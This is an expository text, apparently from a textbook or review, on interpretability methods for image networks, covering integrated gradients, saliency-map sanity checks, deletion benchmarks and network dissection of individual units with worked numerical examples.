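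A two-input example shows how integrated gradients handles a ReLU that needs both inputs to activate. Let F = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1). At a point (α, α) on the line between them, F = ReLU(2α − 1). F and both its derivatives are 0 until α reaches 0.5, after which both derivatives are 1. Each derivative averages 0.5 along the line, so each input gets 0.5, and the total of 1 equals the change in F. Multiplying the gradient at (1, 1) by the input instead gives each input 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1.

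Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). However, an input's attribution doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing that input. Setting a₁ alone to 0 makes F drop by 1, twice the 0.5 that integrated gradients assigned to it. An occlusion map would give 1 to each input. The values differ because occlusion measures the effect of removing one input, whereas integrated gradients divides a total that the two inputs produce only together.

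The paper's case for the method is an argument from axioms. Besides completeness, it includes these:

- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad satisfies this too.
- **Dummy.** An input that never affects the output gets zero.
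- **Linearity.** If one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Path methods accumulate a network's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input image. They are the only attribution methods that always satisfy four conditions: networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, a pixel that doesn't affect the output gets zero, the attributions for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their attributions, and the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients, which follows a straight line, is the only path method that always gives equal shares to two pixels that play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both images.

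This leaves the choice of a path method, and of a baseline, to the user. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where an average over several paths is just as defensible. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline at (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over every order, assigns 0.5 to each. They call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, counts the agreement between several sets of axioms in favour of integrated gradients, but adds that every one of the later uniqueness proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

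With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get no attribution however the network uses them. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by the input also copies the photograph's edges onto the map, which mattered a great deal when researchers later tried the method on untrained networks.

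### Replacing the weights with random numbers

At a minimum, a heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to check whether heat maps meet this requirement.

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back until every layer is random, and recomputes the heat maps at each step. In Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Another version of the test randomises each layer on its own and leaves the others trained. The experiments also covered smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

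The second test compares the heat maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The images show digits or clothing, and after shuffling, a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. Each network with shuffled labels was trained until it had memorised over 95% of the training set, but it does no better than guessing on new images.

The result of comparing two maps depends on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution and correlated the rankings, once using signed values and once using absolute values. If one map gives three pixels attributions of 5, −3 and 1 and the other gives them −5, 3 and −1, the rankings by absolute value agree perfectly although every sign has flipped. They also used two measures of visual similarity, one that compares local structure and one that compares the directions of edges.

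Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues list only these two methods as passing. SmoothGrad maps, like gradient maps, changed when the researchers shuffled the labels. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests, because on the measure of local structure, its maps from randomised versions of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. A coarse, smooth blob may score as similar on this measure even when it has moved somewhat.

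Guided backpropagation failed the test, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by another map. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter which layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The maps from the trained network and from one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have relied on the trained network's map to learn what it had learned about bones.

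In the label test, the guided backpropagation heat map changed visibly, but it still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit when the network had learned only random labels.

After many layers of Inception v3 had been randomised, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The signs therefore depended on what the network had learned, while the recognisable shape came largely from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the image was the cause by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for digits, where the background is zero.

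### Edges without learning

Adebayo and colleagues showed some of the maps side by side with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network, and the two looked closely alike. Since objects have edges, an edge detector will often mark the parts of a photograph that a person would expect to matter, and a viewer who has just read the label "bird" can easily take an outline of a bird as the reason for the label.

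Even the true gradient can show edges in a network that has learned nothing. The two-weight filter from the first section becomes a complete, untrained network if we sum its ReLU outputs along the row to get a score. On the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1, the only active ReLU is at the white-to-black edge, so the gradient of the score is 1 for the pixel left of that edge, −1 for the pixel right of it, and 0 everywhere else. Adebayo and colleagues make the same argument for a single 3-by-3 filter. In a uniform region, every ReLU near a pixel is in the same state, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel and changes only where the image does.

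Nie and colleagues had already worked out why guided backpropagation in particular redraws the photograph. Take a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For one patch of the image, *p*, the guided backpropagation map of a class is a sum over the filters:

Σ ReLU(vᵢ) × wᵢ, over all filters i with wᵢ · p > 0

Here wᵢ is a filter and vᵢ is the weight connecting its output at that position to the class. The forward ReLU removes every filter that responds negatively to the patch, so the average of the rest resembles the patch, much as it does in a deconvnet with max pooling. The class affects the result only through vᵢ. Because the backward ReLU has removed the negative values, the factor in front of the filters is never negative, and with many filters it averages to about the same positive number for every class. This leaves the patch, and reassembling the patches reproduces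 the photograph.

The true gradient uses vᵢ instead of ReLU(vᵢ). Half of these values are negative and their average is zero, so the filters cancel and the map is noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing.

The number of filters needed for the recovery grows with the filters' size. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A network in which every hidden neuron is connected to the whole image reconstructed a small picture worse with 70,000 neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters. The maps are therefore crisp partly because of the architecture.

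Training has only a limited effect on the guided backpropagation map. In a trained VGG-16, the convolutional layers filter out some patches, so the background fades and the object stands out. When Nie and colleagues made the dense layers random and kept the convolutional layers trained, the map barely changed, even though the dense layers turn the features into classes. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map for the new label still showed the panda.

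This casts doubt on an earlier use of the method by Grün and colleagues, who compared guided backpropagation maps from four networks on two photographs and observed that more accurate networks gave more sharply focused maps. The networks also differ in depth and filter sizes, which can change how focused a map is even when the classes depend on the same things.

### Was the test fair?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that a heat map may stay the same after the network is randomised because of the task, not the explanation method. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network also responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps will match even if the method is perfectly faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs have a milder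 form of the problem, since many show one object in the middle.

They put this in terms of causal inference. The task determines which network comes out of training and also which images the researcher tests it on, so it can create a similarity between maps that has nothing to do with the method. To measure the effect of training on a map for image x, one should therefore average over several tasks t that could have contained this image:

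effect(x) = Σ [S(x; trained on t) − S(x; random)] × P(t | x)

S is the heat map, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task t given the image x. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used one natural task for each dataset.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another task, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboons. They fine-tuned a network to name the class of the photograph from the first group, and it reached about 77% accuracy.

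Guided backpropagation passed the corrected test. In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the trained network's map marked the espresso and left out the baboon, while the random network's map marked both. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that their corrected version may be too easy to be very useful.

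Their result rules out the strongest reading of the 2018 paper, that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's weights in general, but it does not show that the method can explain a particular label. Baboons never determined the answer in these pairs, so a network could learn to filter out baboon patches in its convolutional layers for every class. Nie and colleagues had found this kind of filtering. A map that reflects it can show which things the network ignores altogether without showing which of the remaining things led to "espresso" instead of "banana". A stricter test would put two relevant objects in one picture and compare the maps for both labels. Guided backpropagation did badly on that test in VGG-16.

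Passing the test proves little, because a program that drew new random dots for every network would also pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) argues more generally that a sanity check tests a combination of method, network and task, so a pass or a fail may not hold for a new problem.

### Deleting the marked pixels

Another way to test a heat map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the class score falls. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) describe the usual form of this test in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of class probability as regions are removed one by one, starting with the most important. The *insertion* score is the same area when the regions are added back in that order to a blank or blurred image. A good map gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Jeanneret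 et al. warn that raw scores can't be compared between networks whose probabilities are calibrated differently, so they rescale each curve first.

Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected such tests in 2017 because a photograph with holes looks unlike anything in the training set, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Jain and colleagues later found that blacking out patches shifted predictions towards "crossword puzzle", which shows that the worry was justified. Checking whether the map falls on the labelled object doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, an accurate map will highlight the leaf and do worse on this check.

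In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) deleted the pixels each method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the damaged images and measured how much accuracy fell. The new network had seen such holes throughout training, so any loss should come from missing information rather than from unfamiliar holes. Many popular methods, including the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, did no better than deleting pixels at random. The only methods that did better were some that combine many noisy maps, including one that averages the squares of the gradients instead of the gradients themselves.

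This is evidence against using these maps to find the informative pixels in a dataset. It is weaker evidence about whether they explain the original network, because retraining measures what a network could use rather than what the original did use. If an image shows two equally good clues and the original network used only one, an accurate map will mark that one, but a retrained network can switch to the other and lose no accuracy.

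### A limit on complete attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all attribution methods that are complete and linear in the senses given above, including any not yet developed. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, another widely used method. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks. Under these conditions, there are cases in which someone who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves does no better than random guessing.

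Completeness can force two functions to have the same attribution even when they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose f(x) = x, while g rises from 0 at a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at a slope of −2. Both functions are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen, and its large positive value could lead them to expect g to rise.

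The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. It does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and would correctly give 1 for f and −2 for g. The gradient can fail in other cases, as the flat function showed. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to tasks for which people commonly want heat maps: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it should not be using, and working out what a person would have to change to get a different decision.

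They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. For f and g, one extra evaluation at 1.1 is enough to answer the question.

### What people get from a heat map

A heat map with mathematical flaws could still help people understand a network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study, 43 workers saw heat maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 61.23% with guided Grad-CAM.

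In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both had labelled correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly better. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM. The workers evidently noticed a real difference between the networks without seeing either make a mistake.

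It is less clear what the workers were responding to. Both kinds of map in this comparison failed the randomisation test two years later, and the workers did not see plain Grad-CAM maps, which passed. The four-network comparison by Grün and colleagues would suggest that VGG-16 may have looked more reliable because its maps were neater. That impression led to the right answer because VGG-16 was the better network, but it would have misled the workers if a worse network had produced the neater maps.

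Neither study asked people to predict what a network would do with a new or altered image, which would be a more direct test of understanding. Someone who has learned from a heat map that a network relies on hairstyles should be able to predict how it will label a nurse with short hair, and researchers can then run the network to check.

### What the maps are still good for

Researchers have not agreed on a best method. Chaszczewicz notes that many of the proposed quality measures have been found unreliable, and that a method that succeeds on artificial images with a known right answer may not succeed on real ones. A map is easier to defend when it is used to answer a question that suits the way it was calculated.

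The plain gradient correctly describes how a class score responds to very small changes in the pixels, and SmoothGrad gives a steadier average of it if the noise stays within the range of real images. Grad-CAM takes little compute and gives a first look at which region contributed to a class, but its resolution is too coarse to show what in the region mattered. Integrated gradients suits cases where the sum of the attributions has a meaning and there is a natural baseline, preferably with the signs displayed. Guided backpropagation is the hardest to justify, because the sharp detail that made it popular also appears in maps from random networks.

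Some researchers have instead changed the network so that the heat map follows directly from how it computes its answer. Jeanneret and colleagues did this with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and normally mixes information between them at every layer. Their version keeps each patch's information separate and adds up the patches' contributions at the end to get the class score, or logit. The heat map shows these contributions, so its values sum to the logit without a baseline or a path, but the network is somewhat less accurate.

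## Network dissection: matching units to named concepts

Network dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, measures how well a concept's name fits a unit, which Zeiler and Fergus did not do for channel names such as "dog faces". It scores each unit as a detector of every concept in turn, such as lamps, grass or wheels, and labels the unit with the concept that scores best.

### How a unit gets its label

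Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of labelled images into one, called Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides on the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, lists 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts in Broden. The concepts are objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

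The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation at every position. This takes only a forward pass.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at just 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image, interpolating between the grid points.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold. These form the unit's mask.
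5. Compare the mask with the marked region for each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU).

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either one)

Suppose that, over the whole dataset, a unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, lamps cover 8,000, and 1,500 pixels are in both. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 11,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500 / 11,500, about 0.13. The counts include all images with labels of the relevant type, so a unit can't score well just because its few strongest images all show lamps.

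Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. In the example, an overlap of 500 pixels would give an IoU of 500 / 12,500 = 0.04, so a slightly larger overlap would make the unit a lamp detector, even though almost 90% of the mask would lie on something other than lamps. Many units score higher. The slides list a car unit at 0.13 and a road unit at 0.15 in AlexNet, and Bau and colleagues' project page lists a train unit at 0.293 in ResNet, a much deeper network.

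To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from network dissection and some from people who had described the same units. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, break down the results by type of concept:

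| Layer | Units people could describe | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrases approved | Dissection labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The table leaves out parts, materials and scenes, which make up the rest, and supports the usual view that early layers detect colours and textures and later ones detect objects. The approval rates cover only units that people could describe, so the 71% in layer 5 applies to 194 of the 256 units. Some disagreements are more about wording than substance. For example, people called one layer-4 unit "windows", and dissection labelled it "chequered".

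### Counting detectors in different networks

Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches. By this count, in the last convolutional layer, ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the figures for objects alone:

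| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes produced detectors for more kinds of object, although the labels name only scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene is made up of several objects, so detecting a bed helps a network recognise a bedroom. In the networks trained on ImageNet, the most common detectors were for dogs.

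The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret because ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, which gives ResNet many more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their longer paper, and when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. They also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, after replacing the dense layers with a simpler output stage. Many more concepts appeared, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

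Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs, reassembling a cut-up picture, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Bau and colleagues found that these networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and that none came close to networks trained on labelled images. The detectors often suited the task. The colourisation network, which saw only grey images, had almost no colour detectors. The sound network had units for people and cars, which make noise. According to the slides by Zhou and colleagues, the sound network's car unit had an IoU of 0.063. A tree unit in the colourisation network scored 0.039, just below the cut-off.

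Dropout, a common training technique, also changed the counts. It switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The standard AlexNet uses it in the dense layers. When Bau and colleagues trained the network without it, they found more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and accuracy on Places205 fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. The effect depends on which layer dropout is applied to. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied it to the last convolutional layer, and far fewer units there matched a concept.

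Batch normalisation speeds up learning by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard average and spread during training. It significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, so a more accurate network can have fewer units that match a concept.

Labels can also change during training. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, and some units responded first to roads and later to cars. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their label. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, which suggests that the new detector reused a response to pale colours or textures.

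### The rotation test

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units. If that were true in general, labelling units one by one would be pointless. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing the units in a way that loses no information.

Suppose unit A responds to lamps and unit B to grass. Replace them with two mixtures:

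C = 0.6A + 0.8B

D = −0.8A + 0.6B

A lamp that gives A = 10 and B = 0 now gives C = 6 and D = −8. Grass that gives A = 0 and B = 10 gives C = 8 and D = 6. C is positive for both lamps and grass, so neither label fits it well. The original activations are still easy to recover. For example, A = 0.6C − 0.8D, which for the lamp is 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. The next layer could include this calculation in its weights and produce the same output as before.

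Rotating a layer's activations changes the axes along which they are measured but not the distances between them. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues confirmed that a network can still use the rotated units. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and retrained the dense layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

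The result is strong evidence against the claim that any direction is as interpretable as a unit. It also shows that a layer's accuracy does not determine how many detectors it has, since two layers can hold the same information and have very different numbers of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lowers the number because it lets training rotate the axes in this way more easily.

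Rotation also showed a weakness in judging units by the images that activate them most. For some concepts, such as heads, the best mixture's top images looked as consistent as a single unit's, but the mixture had a lower IoU over the whole dataset.

Bau told MIT News (2017) that networks seemed to be "trying to approximate getting a grandmother neuron", an imagined brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The test doesn't establish this, because a random mixture of 256 units is easy to outperform, and a deliberate combination of two or three might match a concept better than any single unit does. ResNet also has 774 detectors for 84 objects, which is an average of about nine per object rather than one each.

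### Do selective units matter?

In 2018 Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether networks depend on units with high class selectivity. They compared a unit's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to reduce performance less, though this was mostly due to the early layers. Batch normalisation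 again made units less selective. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the input that activates a unit most, "may be misleading".

They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as beds or snow. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found another reason the damage looked so small. When they switched off a bed unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Each class makes up only 1/365 of the test, so a fall of 23 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

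More than half the units in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy by over 10% for at least one class when switched off one at a time. Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes will exaggerate the effect of any ablation, so a comparison is needed. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random mixtures of units, which did less damage to their worst-affected class than single units did. Class selectivity predicted damage to the worst-affected class well, although it predicted overall damage poorly. The two papers' measurements are therefore compatible, but the single-class results weaken the warning that selective units may be a distraction.

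Ablation can miss a unit's importance if another unit does the same job, because removing either one may do no harm, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because it tests a network that learned with those units present. As an alternative, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. Networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions of the image. Encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, according to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which also found that selectivity matters most in the early epochs of training.

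### Switching units off in a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) combined dissection with ablation to study the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. The units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A low IoU can therefore understate how well a unit detects an object, perhaps because the unit need not cover the whole airplane to detect one.

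To find the units that mattered for ski resorts, Bau and colleagues switched off each unit in turn and measured the damage on training images. The four most important had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. They then tested groups of units on new images, in a task where the network had to tell ski resorts from all other scenes and guessing would again give 50%:

| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
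|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a few units carry most of the information about each class. It is weaker evidence that the labels describe what those units detect, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and looked up the labels afterwards. The ablation does not show that the "snow" unit helps the network recognise ski resorts by detecting snow rather than, say, any large white area, although snow and mountains are plausible cues for that class. Editing the snow in the photographs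 could test this. The units that mattered for many classes did tend to match concepts better than those that mattered for one class or none.

Bau and colleagues also used the labels to examine an adversarial attack, in which an imperceptible change to an image made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The attack lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of the bed, head and sofa units. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those important to the original class and the target class.

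### Adding doors and removing trees

The second half of the 2020 study tests the labels more directly. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. The generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit can't be detecting trees, but may help to draw them. Bau and colleagues compared the units' masks with the objects in the finished pictures and found the most matches in the middle layers.

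In a generator of outdoor church scenes, the researchers switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree disappeared, the picture showed the walls and windows behind it. In this case the researchers labelled the units before the intervention, and the label correctly predicted its effect.

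Almost half the tree area remained, so the prediction was only partly right, and other units must also have contributed to the trees. Bau and colleagues found a similarly imperfect match in a generator of kitchen images. A unit that matched windows predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but some pictures had windows even when the unit was inactive.

They also forced 20 door units to be highly active at a chosen place in the church scenes. This usually produced a door on a building, in a size and style that fitted its surroundings, but almost nothing on a tree or in the sky. The label "door" is correct, but the units' effect also depends on what the later layers do with the other activations. The effect of ablating a feature in a game-playing agent can likewise depend on the rest of the network.

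### What the score leaves out

Changing the activation threshold can change a unit's label. Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe two units labelled "painting" and "horse" at the standard threshold of 0.5%. When they loosened the threshold enough, the best label for both became "brown". They argue that the strict threshold reveals what is specific about each unit. This is reasonable, but it means the label describes only the unit's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore scores several ranges of activation separately.

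A fixed threshold also makes the score depend on how common a concept is, because every unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the dataset. If sky covers 10% of the dataset, even a mask that lies entirely on sky has an IoU of at most 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. If an object covers 0.01%, a unit whose mask covers every pixel of it still scores at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, below the 0.04 cut-off for a detector. The exact limits vary because the score leaves out images without the relevant type of label. The cut-off is arbitrary too, though Bau and colleagues found that other values left the ranking of networks unchanged.

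The list of concepts limits what the method can find. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit that detects the corner of a room has no matching concept in Broden, and that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. The method also cannot find a concept that a group of units represents jointly. The 2020 study used a longer list of 1,825 concepts and a segmentation network to mark them in any photograph. That network's average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some of a unit's apparent errors may be the segmentation network's mistakes.

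### Combining concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the Broden dataset but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They could not try every formula, so they began with single concepts, extended the ten best at each step and kept the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces this shortcut, which can miss the best formula, with a search that is certain to find it.

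Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raised the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raised it to 0.17, by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and other pitches but excluding football fields. The unit evidently responded to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the best single word on the list.

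The average IoU over all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was to be expected, because a longer formula gives the search more ways to fit the mask. Even at 0.099, the overlap is only about a tenth of the combined area. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. In 28 cases the concepts shared a visual feature that Broden had no label for. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails.

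### Labels without marked pixels

Later methods don't need marked regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that the method takes any set of images and any list of words, and labels each unit with the word whose match with the images best fits the unit's strongest activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) similarly extends the logical formulas beyond a fixed set of annotations. Automatic labelling also makes large surveys easy. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that "dog" was the most common label in a ResNet-50 layer, assigned to about 146 of its 2,048 units.

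A longer list of words also allows more wrong labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared network dissection with CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50, repeating each on 100 resampled sets of images to see which labels were stable. CLIP-Dissect found some concepts that network dissection had missed, such as "birding", but it also produced "fostering" and "bibliographic", and it is hard to imagine a unit detecting either. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) found spurious labels in a model of how infants learn, and concluded that some units don't correspond to any human concept. CLIP-Dissect always returns a best word, so *From Colors to Classes* discards labels whose match is too weak.

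### Testing the descriptions

By 2025 researchers were using so many different scores for unit descriptions that it was hard to tell which description method worked best. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of these scores. They counted a description as good if it predicts which inputs activate the unit and which do not, and did not consider the unit's effect on the output.

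The six images in their basic example show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the first three, so the right description is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
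| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description is "pet", recall scores "animal" just as highly, and precision does the same for "dog". Only IoU scores "pet" highest. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, modelled on the randomisation test for heat maps. They started with a correct description, then either removed half its labels at random or added enough random ones to double their number. A reliable score should fall both times. IoU fell for 93.6% of units in the first test and 99.8% in the second, and was one of only five scores to pass. Recall never fell when they added labels.

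These results support the score that Bau and colleagues chose in 2017, but not their check with human raters. The raters saw a unit's most active images and judged whether a phrase fit them. This measures recall, so the 71% approval rate can't be used to detect labels that are too general. A rater who sees fifteen pictures of dogs will accept "animal" as readily as "dog".

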